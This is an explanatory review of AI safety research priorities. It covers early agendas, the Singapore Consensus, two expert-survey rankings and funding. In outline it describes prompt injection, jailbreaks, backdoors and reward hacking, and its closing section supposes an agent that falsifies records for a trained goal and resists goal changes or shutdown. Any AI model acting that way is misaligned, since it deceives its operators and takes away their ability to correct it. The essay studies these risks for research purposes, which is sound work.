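# AI Safety Research Priorities: Robustness, Secure Operation and Identifying Risks in Advance

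## What robustness, secure operation and risk identification mean

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Much of its practical work serves three aims. Robustness is a system's ability to behave as intended on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs designed to make it fail. Secure operation means running a system so that outsiders cannot steal or hijack it and the system cannot act beyond what its operators authorised. Risk identification, a step in risk management, means finding possible sources of harm, the events they could cause and the consequences, before estimating how likely those events are.

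A self-driving car that stops at clean, upright stop signs is robust to the extent that it also stops at signs that lean, are half covered by snow or have been painted on by a prankster. A program that reads a manager's email and pays the firm's bills operates securely if nobody outside the firm can copy it or take control of it, and if it has no way to pay a bill that nobody approved. Risk identification means working out in advance what could go wrong and what harm could follow. A shopkeeper does this before opening day by noting that rain will wet the floor by the door and that a customer could slip there and break a hip. Estimating how likely this is comes later.

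Harm from an AI system can come from an accident, misuse or an attack, and the remedy depends on which. Suppose the email program misreads a request and deletes a folder of contracts. That is an accident in the sense used in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), where a system designed for a particular task produces harmful results that its designers did not expect. If the manager has the program write letters that trick pensioners out of their savings, that is misuse, because the program works as designed and the harm comes from its user. In an attack, someone turns the system against its rightful owner, for example a stranger whose email contains an order to forward the firm's bank details. Researchers call this particular attack a prompt injection, meaning that a third party plants instructions in material an AI system reads and the system follows them.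 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrates the difference between an attack and misuse with two criminals, one who fools a face-recognition system and one who trains a hacking program to break into a website.

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from doing or enabling harm. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its safeguards exist to prevent. The user attacks the safeguard, usually to misuse the model. Because attack and misuse can overlap in this way, engineers start from a threat model, a stated account of who or what could cause harm, by what route and with what resources.

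### From training to tools

Most current work on these aims concerns language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean vast amounts of text and other material. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the network processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback,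 for instance, people rate the model's answers and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more likely, including refusals of harmful requests. Developers next build the model into a system, with a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful inputs and outputs. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight, while others keep them private and let customers send requests over the internet. Further software can give the model a memory, a browser or control of a computer. A system that uses such tools to plan and take actions over several steps, with little human involvement, is an AI agent.

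### Safety and security

The AI safety and AI security research communities both study failures of these systems, but they disagree about where one field ends and the other begins. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates them by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. The paper illustrates the difference with the example of sending a message. The sender can append a checksum, a number computed from the text, which the receiver recomputes to detect changes caused by noise on the line. This doesn't protect against a forger, who can alter the text and compute a new checksum. Detecting forgery requires a code that nobody can compute without a secret key.

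Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish the two terms by what needs protecting. Safety protects the outside world from the system, and security protects the system from malicious people. This usually gives the same answer as the test of intent. Plain misuse is harder to classify, because the manager who swindles pensioners intends harm but doesn't attack any part of the system. Qi and colleagues worry that, because the terms are vague, researchers will call for "AI safety" rules and assume that these cover attacks, while the officials who write them read the term narrowly and leave attacks out. The US National Science Foundation has already drawn a narrow boundary in a programme on safe learning systems, which explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries.

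Intent also changes how to reason about probabilities. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary question in a million. At a million questions a day, it gives about one dangerous answer a day, and the developer can estimate that rate from past data and try to lower it. An attacker who learns which question triggers the answer gets it every time. Qi and colleagues note that security engineers therefore prefer to plan for the worst case, while safety engineers can often work with averages. The same difference underlies a dispute about jailbreaks. Critics have pointed out that a model tricked into explaining how to build a bomb tends to give naive, impractical answers, so little harm follows. From a security standpoint, the safeguard has still failed, and a more capable model with an equally weak safeguard would be more dangerous.

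Post-training and filters reduce accidental harm, even where a determined attacker gets past them. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, therefore treats baseline safety and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties. Testers first put unmodified questions to a system, then repeat the test under adversarial pressure with the same hazards and grading. The drop in the system's safety score between the two rounds is its "Resilience Gap".

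### Three research agendas, 2015 to 2021

The research programme behind the three aims goes back to a 2015 conference on the future of AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) drew on suggestions from the conference's participants, and over 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. The paper divides computer science research on robust AI into four areas. The guiding question is "Did I build the system right?" for verification and "Did I build the right system?" for validity. Security is about preventing unauthorised parties from deliberately manipulating a system. Control deals with what happens after a mistake: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

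Verification proves that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the proof is correct, the system can cause harm because the real world violates φ or because the engineers wrote down the wrong ψ. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have concerned the state of the floor. A proof cannot reveal this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against. The 2015 agenda also contains an early version of secure operation. If validity and control remained unsolved, it might be useful to build "containers" for AI systems, and security engineers would then have to defend against attacks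 from within a system as well as from outside.

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues took up a narrower subject, leaving security to neighbouring fields and concentrating on accidents. They chose problems that researchers could already study on existing machine learning systems. They argued that this work could be justified without invoking superintelligent machines, and that invoking them could make the discussion speculative. Their running example was an office cleaning robot. Two of the problems arise when designers specify the wrong objective. The robot might knock over a vase because doing so is faster (a negative side effect), or earn its reward for a mess-free office by disabling its own camera (reward hacking). A third arises when the objective is right but there is no practical way to check it often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the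 staff about every object (scalable oversight). The other two involve learning. A robot that experiments with mopping may put a wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and strong cleaning products that worked in a factory may do damage in an office (distributional shift).

Distributional shift is the item on this list closest to robustness. A model learns from data with distribution *p* and then has to work on data with distribution *q*. It should often perform well on *q*, and it should signal when it is performing badly. One family of remedies assumes that the relation between an input *x* and its correct output *y* stays the same, *p*(*y*|*x*) = *q*(*y*|*x*), and that only the mix of inputs changes. A developer can then weight each training example by *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). If pets appear in 1% of the training scenes and 10% of the scenes in the new office, each training scene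 with a pet gets a weight of ten. Amodei and colleagues identified two weaknesses. The first is that when the distributions are far apart, the variance of the estimate becomes very large or infinite. A robot that never met a pet in training has no example to reweight, and they suggested it might try to wash the pet with soap. The second is that the assumption is untestable, so the method can fail without warning.

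The 2016 list added a set of experiments to run, such as toy environments full of pitfalls for a learning robot. It also included a forecast that the problems would grow as reinforcement learning spread, environments became more complex and systems became more autonomous.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the list five years later. It grouped the work under robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying hazards), alignment (steering systems towards human values) and systemic safety (reducing hazards in the setting where people use a system). Robustness now covered deliberate attacks as well as rare events. Monitoring covered two newer concerns. One was that a model can gain abilities as it grows without explicit training in them, as OpenAI's language model GPT-3 did with arithmetic, and developers can hardly guard against an ability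 they do not know a model has. The other was backdoors, which are flaws that an adversary plants during training and that stay hidden until a chosen trigger appears. Systemic safety added the insecure software and fallible institutions around the model.

The paper's appendix explains the division with a wet floor, like the shopkeeper's. Risk is the prevalence of a hazard, times people's exposure to it, times the damage it does. Systemic safety lowers prevalence, like a fan that dries the floor. Monitoring lowers exposure, like a warning sign. Robustness makes a system less vulnerable, just as young adults are less vulnerable to a fall than the elderly. To extend the analogy, alignment is like a floor that does not get slippery.

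*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contains a similar comparison: the 2016 list centres on alignment and robustness, and the 2021 list widens safety to monitoring and systemic effects. Set against the three aims, the agendas line up roughly like this:

| Aim | Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Verification, validity | Distributional shift | Rare events, adversarial inputs |
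| Secure operation | Security, control | Left to related fields, apart from safe exploration | Cybersecurity around the model |
| Risk identification | No heading of its own | No heading of its own | Monitoring: anomalies, backdoors, unexpected abilities |

### What general-purpose models and agents changed

The cleaning robot had one job, and its designers could at least try to write down what doing it well meant. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks, so there is no complete ψ to check it against. Its developers have to test it to find out what it can do, and students, programmers and fraudsters all use the same model. Misuse, which the 2016 paper had set aside, became a central concern. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, multiple developers released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help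 novices develop weapons. These were frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability at a given time. Older problems remain, and adversarial robustness still has its own entry in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Agents made each failure more serious. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a prompt injection that may make a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent with tools run unauthorised code or leak private data. The paper adds that a minor error early in a long task can cascade into a consequential action, often while no human is watching. If each step of a fifty-step task has a 99% chance of going right, independently of the others, the chance that all fifty go right is only about 60%. Agents also have memory and passwords that an attacker can steal.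 An agent that acts beyond its instructions is the attack "from within" that the 2015 agenda classed as long-term research.

### Defence in depth

Because no single safeguard works reliably, AI developers combine several different ones so that one failure does not lead to harm. This approach is called defence in depth, and engineers of nuclear reactors and computer networks used it long before AI developers did. A typical combination is a safety-trained model, filters on inputs and outputs, and a monitor that checks the content. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers as adopting this strategy across training, deployment and monitoring after deployment.

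The benefit of layering defenses depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, meaning that an attack that passes one layer is no more likely than any other to pass the next, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of attacks pass all three. If the layers share a weakness, so that every attack that passes the first also passes the others, together they miss 10%, the same as one layer alone.

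Real stacks probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose 2% of attacks exploit a weakness common to all three layers, and the layers fail independently on the rest. If each layer still misses 10% of all attacks, it misses 8 of the other 98 in every hundred, or about 8.2%. The stack then misses the shared 2% plus roughly 0.05%, about twenty times what it would miss if the layers were fully independent. Two more layers with the same weakness would stop nearly all of the 0.05% but none of the 2%. Attackers also look for what works, so once someone finds the common weakness, attacks that exploit it can grow from 2% of the total to most of it.

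Dung and Mai (2025) compare independent and correlated failures in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten independent techniques that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together one time in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. Accidents, like attackers, can make safeguards fail together. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes an accident in which a bomb with four safety mechanisms fell from an aircraft that broke up. The break-up disabled two of the mechanisms, and the fall disengaged a third.

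Dung and Mai examined how independent the layers are in AI by checking seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, or specific ways a technique can go wrong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was open to five of them. One is extreme growth in ability, because people cannot give accurate feedback on work far beyond their own skills. Another is a model that only appears aligned during training. Two related techniques, one in which an AI model supplies the ratings and one in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, were open to the same five and also to collusion between models. For these two, the danger in growing ability is a sudden jump that leaves the supervising model too far behind. The overlap arises because all three work through the same training process. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to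 a more reliable one that fails where the others do. They call the analysis exploratory. It is based on reasoning about each technique, not on measured failure rates, so it shows where failures could coincide but not how often they would.

Using AI to check AI adds another source of correlation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one family of models writes, defends and tests. The models share blind spots, and evidence from many pairs of models indicates that their errors become more similar as they become more capable. A model acting as judge also tends to favour models that resemble it. The builder can therefore introduce a flaw that the defender and tester both miss because they share its blind spot, even though the three stages are nominally separate.

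## How research priorities are chosen

Researchers have more open problems than they have money or people, so somebody has to decide what comes first. Since 2025, several groups have tried to help set priorities. At meetings in Singapore, scientists and officials from rival countries drafted a common agenda, which has wide support but leaves most of its contents unranked. Two research teams asked experts to score lists of topics and calculated exact rankings from the scores, though each ranking depends on very few ratings.

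### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025. A committee of eight scientists, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song, had prepared a draft, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report* and existing agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text over several rounds to record points of broad agreement. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the result.

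Participants from 13 countries updated the agenda in the same way at a second meeting in May 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as officials from the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. They describe a process of comments and redrafting, with no vote or scoring.

The 2026 edition groups research into four areas. Suppose a company is about to release an agent that books travel. In risk assessment, testers estimate how severe and how likely the possible harms are, such as the agent paying for a hotel that does not exist. In development, engineers specify what the agent may do, build it and check that it meets the specification. In control, operators watch the running agent's payments and stop suspicious ones. Societal resilience concerns everyone else, such as banks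 that can quickly reverse a fraudulent booking. Robustness belongs mostly to development, secure operation to development and control, and risk identification to risk assessment.

In 2025 resilience was a short subsection at the end of the chapter on control. Bengio and colleagues made it a separate area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. One of their examples is sexual deepfakes. In a UNICEF survey covering 11 countries, an estimated 1.2 million children reported that someone had turned their images into explicit fakes within the past year. Part of the cause is that anyone can now download models that make such videos and switch off their filters. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a safeguard on a closed model may keep a dangerous ability from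 becoming widely available for less than a year.

The 2025 edition had a section on metrology, the science of measurement, and a paragraph on corrigibility, which means ensuring that a powerful agent lets authorised people change its goals or shut it down, but neither subject has its own place in the 2026 main report. The "AGI and ASI control problem", about systems that match or far exceed human ability, became a section on "highly capable AI systems". New material covers models that can tell when they are being tested, and companies that use AI to oversee their own AI. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task needs.

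The 2026 edition singles out three needs as critical after the past year's developments: preventing and withstanding misuse, making open-weight models safer, and finding tests and controls that still work when a model behaves in ways that undermine them. Its guide for policymakers explains what is holding each field back. For child sexual abuse images, the science is comparatively mature, and the obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and tools. This suggests that funding wider use of existing detection methods would do more good than funding a new one. The guide does not help a funder choose between fields such as child safety and biological weapons, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their contributors do not all agree on how to prioritise the objectives.

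#### What rivals can share

Bengio and colleagues base much of their case for an international agenda on "areas of mutual interest", which are subjects competitors can work on together with little disadvantage to themselves. Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but collaborate on safety information and standards, since a crash can frighten passengers away from both. The same reasoning applies to AI, they argue, because a few prominent incidents in any one place could make people worldwide reluctant to use it.

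Training-data filters are the simplest example. A company loses almost nothing by giving away a filter that removes weapon-making protocols, because no developer benefits from training on those protocols. Other candidates are risk thresholds, which are levels of measured ability or risk that require a set response, and hardware that lets a company prove what it is running without revealing its secrets.

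Some safety work is harder to share. Song and colleagues note that a country might want to warn others about a dangerous system, but that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could be too sensitive to pass on. They also propose that rivals pool reports of serious incidents, as aircraft makers do. Every developer gains from reading a report, but the company that files it exposes its own failure.

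#### Incidents that existing methods could have prevented

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues conclude that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck. According to the executive summary, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. The chapter on development makes the weaker claim that established methods of prompting, fine-tuning, red-teaming and monitoring "likely" could have prevented some of them. The difference between "many" and "some" matters because Bengio and colleagues give no count. They write that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives had not been enough to make companies act.

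If a company skips a test that it knows how to run, a better test will not help unless something makes the company run it. The 2026 edition therefore includes research into why organisations fail to apply safeguards, and how faster audits, better internal processes and more transparency might change that. It excludes policy research, although it concludes that technical solutions will be far from sufficient without policy.

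### A ranking of 105 research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to rank research priorities, which consensus documents do not do. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written papers typical of each area, to rate them. Fifty-three took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each picked the broad categories they knew and rated the areas inside them, so each area received about five ratings on average.

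Respondents stated how far they agreed with two claims, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The claim about importance was that solving the area's core challenges, and putting the solutions to use, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The claim about tractability was that about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged each set of ratings and multiplied the two averages:

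promise = importance × tractability

The highest possible score is 25. These areas came top, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
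| 3 | Tests of whether a model deceives, schemes, persuades or understands its own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Tools for monitoring what agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Risk identification ranks highest of the three aims. O'Brien and colleagues count six of the top ten areas as concerning better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Secure operation has mixed rankings, with agent monitoring fourth and the security of model weights 31st. Robustness ranks low. Of the 76 areas that received enough ratings, defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections came 51st, and robustness to small, deliberate changes in the input 65th.

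A low score for promise can hide a high score for importance. O'Brien and colleagues list nine areas that respondents rated at least 4 for importance but markedly lower for tractability:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain of hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 |
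| Preventing a model from copying its weights elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Securing weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing, which isolates data and weights in protected hardware during use | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting altered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it "knows" internally | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones step by step | 4.00 | 3.22 |

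Most of these are security engineering, and the rest involve understanding or supervising models. Their tractability scores apply to a budget of $10 million over two years. A respondent who thinks securing a supply chain would take $200 million and five years should disagree that the smaller budget would achieve much, even if they think the problem can be solved. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend larger, longer programmes for infrastructure security.

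#### How much weight the order can bear

The top-ranked area's position depends on three importance ratings, all of them 5. If one of the three respondents had chosen "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the average would have been (5 + 5 + 4) / 3 = 4.67 and the promise score 4.67 × 4.25 = 19.83, which would have put the area third. That change lowers the score by about 1.4 points, and only 2.1 points separate first place from fifth.

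Small changes in ratings can shift rankings just as easily in the bottom half of the list. Jailbreak and prompt-injection defence ranked 51st with a score of 12.19, based on four ratings for importance, averaging 3.75, and four for tractability, averaging 3.25. If one rating in each set were a single step higher, the score would be 14.00 and the area would rank joint 37th. Its 51st place is therefore not a good reason to cut a robustness budget.

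Some results depend less on any one rater. Detecting hidden or previously unmeasured abilities ranked sixth, with 16 ratings on each question and close agreement among the raters. If one rater had marked its importance a step lower, its score would have fallen by less than 0.3. For a funder who wants a low-risk choice, this ranking is better evidence than the first-place one.

Some of the survey's problems would remain even with more responses. Because people rated only fields they knew, each area had a different set of judges. An area may rank highly because it is promising or because its specialists are enthusiastic, and O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this bias because the survey was anonymous. The scale also measures how strongly people agree that solving a problem would "significantly" reduce risk, not how large the reduction would be. If respondents strongly agree about two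 problems, both score 5, even if solving one would save ten times as many lives as solving the other.

A further 29 areas have no rank because too few people rated them. They include every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, and all the research on systems other than language models, such as robots. The missing ranks are not evidence that these areas matter less. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional and ask readers to treat them as one piece of evidence among many. Their broadest result, which does not depend on the exact ranking, is that 52 of the 53 respondents considered at least one area both important and tractable.

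### A ranking for AI security

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower field, the overlap between cybersecurity and AI, which includes the theft of models, AI-assisted hacking and the containment of malicious agents. It covers a wider range of remedies, including policies and institutions as well as technical research. Most of the team work at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, or at RAND, a US research organisation.

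The team invited 30 senior experts to preliminary interviews and spoke to five. These interviews helped the team draw up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society proposed more and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The final list had 68 projects. Seven other experts then scored the effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for existing work on each one.

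Gekker and colleagues converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, to match the wording of the guide they had given to participants. A rating of 5 therefore raises the average much more than any other rating. If ten people all give a project 4, it averages 10. If three of the ten give it 5 instead, the average rises to 37. The highest score in the study was 46.89, so at least two in five raters must have given that project a 5, since no other rating contributes more than 10.

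Such a scale makes sense if the best projects are many times more valuable than the good ones, a difference that a plain average of marks from 1 to 5 would hide. But a few enthusiastic raters can greatly raise a project's score, and Gekker and colleagues warn that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

For cost-effectiveness they used this formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

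The "+ 1" stands for the new project. If three groups already work on a problem, the formula treats a fourth as contributing a quarter of the value. A project with importance 40 and effort 4 would score 40 / (4 × 1) = 10 if nobody else were working on it, but only 40 / (4 × 4) = 2.5 if three groups were. The two published top tens have little in common:

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
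|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI (46.89) | Public hub of security guidance and tools (2.29) |
| 2 | Sharing information on threats and incidents (46.75) | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (1.27) |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for agents (46.00) | Incident response playbooks (1.00) |
| 4 | Confidential computing (42.73) | Risk management framework for agents (0.84) |
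| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code (41.00) | Threat models of AI attacking its own host (0.65) |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships (38.50) | Sharing information on threats and incidents (0.59) |
| 7 | Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems (36.83) | Security standards (0.54) |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights (35.54) | Analysis of how AI abilities could affect society (0.53) |
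| 9 | Formal verification of security properties (35.20) | Standard terminology (0.51) |
| 10 | Risk management framework for agents (33.14) | Background checks for staff in sensitive jobs (0.48) |

The public hub ranks first for cost-effectiveness even though its importance score, 8.75, is the lowest of the 20 projects whose scores appear in the paper. The formula divided that score by only about 4, because the work would be easy and few others were doing it, whereas it divided the score for confidential computing by roughly 2,000. A small organisation looking for a useful project could reasonably start with the hub, but a government that worked only on the hub would not address the largest problems.

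The published tables also reflect some editing. Gekker and colleagues merged three overlapping projects into one on information sharing, which appears in both lists. Auditing protocols had the second-highest raw score for cost-effectiveness (1.74) but appear only in the list of important projects.

#### Who stands to gain

Gekker and colleagues disclose that their recommendations on red-teaming, audits, security standards and partnerships between governments and AI companies match what Irregular sells. Three of the authors work for Irregular, and two of those three are co-founders who own shares. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring agents, and the recommendations on agents could expand its market.

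Auditing protocols and red-teaming specifications ranked second and third on raw cost-effectiveness. This may reflect the authors' interests, or people who sell a service may have noticed a real need for it. Workshop participants supplied the importance ratings, and separate experts supplied the effort scores. RAND also had independent reviewers read the disclosure and look for features of the method that favoured the authors. But the team drew up the initial list of projects and recruited many of the raters through professional networks, and a review at the end cannot fully correct for either. The recommendations on audits and red-teaming would be stronger if a group that doesn't sell these services also reached them.

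### Why the two rankings differ

Two differences between the 2025 and 2026 expert surveys reflect what each survey covered, not disagreement among the experts. Forecasting new abilities, the top area in 2025, appears in neither of the 2026 top tens. Gekker and colleagues asked about cybersecurity, so tests for help with biological weapons were outside their subject. A national deterrence strategy, the project ranked most important in 2026, is missing from the 2025 survey because O'Brien and colleagues left out policy and governance.

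The survey and the workshop also drew on different people. Of the 43 survey respondents who described themselves, about half were academics, 84% specialised in machine learning or computer science, and one worked mainly for a government. The workshop had seven people from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Someone who has spent a career defending networks against foreign intelligence services is more likely to think of deterrence than someone who trains models.

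The studies also defined "importance" differently. In the survey it concerned severe harm, with a threshold stated in deaths and dollars, while at the workshop it meant significance for advancing AI security, with no comparable threshold. On cost, the survey asked what a fixed budget would buy. The 2026 team asked how much effort a project would take, including coordination and organisational difficulty as well as money.

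Where the lists do overlap, the results are much closer:

| Topic | O'Brien and colleagues: importance, tractability | Gekker and colleagues: importance, cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | 4.57, 3.43 | 42.73, 0.02 |
| Protecting model weights | 4.50, 3.25 | 35.54, 0.03 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00, 2.75 | 35.20, 0.03 |

The match is inexact because the 2026 projects aim at particular solutions, such as a tamper-proof hardware module for weights. Still, two groups of experts, questioned roughly a year apart and in different ways, both judged this work important and hard to advance cheaply. Their agreement is probably more reliable than any single item's position in either ranking.

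### What funders support

Funders do not simply follow the rankings in such lists. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, awarded $25 million for tests of how well agents perform consequential real-world tasks. In a call for proposals that closed in April 2025, it planned to spend $40 million across 21 research areas, including experiments on whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite both as support for areas that their respondents rated highly. Split evenly, the $40 million would provide about $1.9 million per area, well below the $10 million that respondents had in mind when they rated tractability.

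The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, does its own research and funds research by others. Its 2025 research agenda covers risks such as cyber misuse, chemical and biological misuse and autonomous systems, as well as safeguards, control and alignment. Its emphasis on testing fits the survey's results, but its support for longer-term alignment research fits them less well. For example, the Institute's researchers have worked on debate, which came 32nd in the survey. In this method, AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge the answer. In July 2025 the Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control.

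Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, is one of the fund's partners. In early 2025 it also announced $10 million for research on the science of AI safety, emphasising understanding and testing the safety of language models. In the same year it published a map of open problems in securing AI agents. Nicole Nichols and Sella Nevo, two of the map's three authors, later helped to write *AI Security Priorities*. People who write agendas often advise funders and answer surveys too, so agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached it.

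### Disputes over what should come first

#### Lists without an order

Consensus documents are often criticised for listing topics more than ranking them. The agenda grows if every contributor can add a favourite topic and few have reason to remove anyone else's. A funder with $5 million can justify almost any grant by citing some paragraph of the Singapore Consensus.

Its defenders can answer that it would have lost much of its support if it had ranked the topics. Chinese and American companies can agree that incident reporting matters without agreeing that it matters more than defences against biological weapons. The record of the two rankings also suggests that experts may not be able to rank topics precisely. But funders have limited budgets and must choose even when the evidence is poor. A middle course would be to sort topics into a few broad groups and state who disagrees and why.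 This would give funders more guidance than a flat list, without claiming to distinguish 51st place from 37th.

#### Progress that would have happened anyway

Priorities also depend on whether anyone can measure success. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models. On many of the benchmarks, models scored better simply because they were more capable. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher score as progress in safety.

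Developers already have strong commercial reasons to make models more capable. If a truthfulness score rises whenever a model's general knowledge does, a grant to raise that score pays for progress that was going to happen anyway. The same concern led Gekker and colleagues to divide by the number of existing efforts. It gives funders a reason to favour problems that greater capability does not solve by itself.

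A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate with ability. Patients benefit when a model makes fewer false statements about medicine, whatever the cause. The correlation also has limits, because reliability, at least, does not seem to improve automatically with ability. Bengio and colleagues cite later work by Rabanser and colleagues in 2026, which found consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and the real tasks they perform reliably.

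Bengio and colleagues extend the warning to scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker systems can supervise stronger ones. Better oversight could make powerful systems safer, but it could also encourage developers to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. One 2025 survey respondent had a similar worry about the survey's top-ranked area, because research that predicts new abilities might also help developers produce them.

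#### Fix the model or prepare society

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that resilience should come before attempts to make models impossible to misuse. A model usually lacks the context to know what its output is for. The same request for a persuasive email to a company's employees could come from its marketing department or from a fraudster. The email provider can see who sent the message, how many people received it and where its links lead. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be downstream of the model, where they also work against criminals who use a different model or none.

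Open-weight models strengthen this argument, because no company can filter how people use a model on their own computers. The Singapore Consensus partly conceded the point between 2025 and 2026. Bengio and colleagues now write that prevention alone is not reliable once weights are public, and they recommend measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. But they treat resilience as an addition to safer models, not a replacement for them.

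The case for working on both models and society's resilience is strongest where society gets few chances to learn. Banks can adapt to a new kind of fraud after the first thousand cases, but the first case of an engineered pandemic could be the disaster, and even a safeguard that only delays an attacker may give society time to prepare. Bengio and colleagues point out that resilience improves with practice but that the worst events offer few opportunities for it. The choice therefore depends partly on the harm in question, which a single ranking of "models" against "society" would obscure. The 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues can't settle this choice, because they favored work on or around the model and deliberately left out broader policy and social measures.

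#### Robust systems with the wrong aims

Some alignment researchers object for a different reason. They think work on robustness and security mostly deals with people who attack or misuse a system, and does not settle what a much more capable system would itself try to do. An agent that manages a company's accounts could resist every jailbreak and every thief and still falsify the records, if training had given it a goal that false records would help it achieve. Making such an agent more robust might even make it harder to correct. In the 2025 Singapore edition, Song and colleagues noted that it is hard to guarantee, even in theory, that an agent pursuing goals has no incentive to interfere when people try to change those goals or shut it down.

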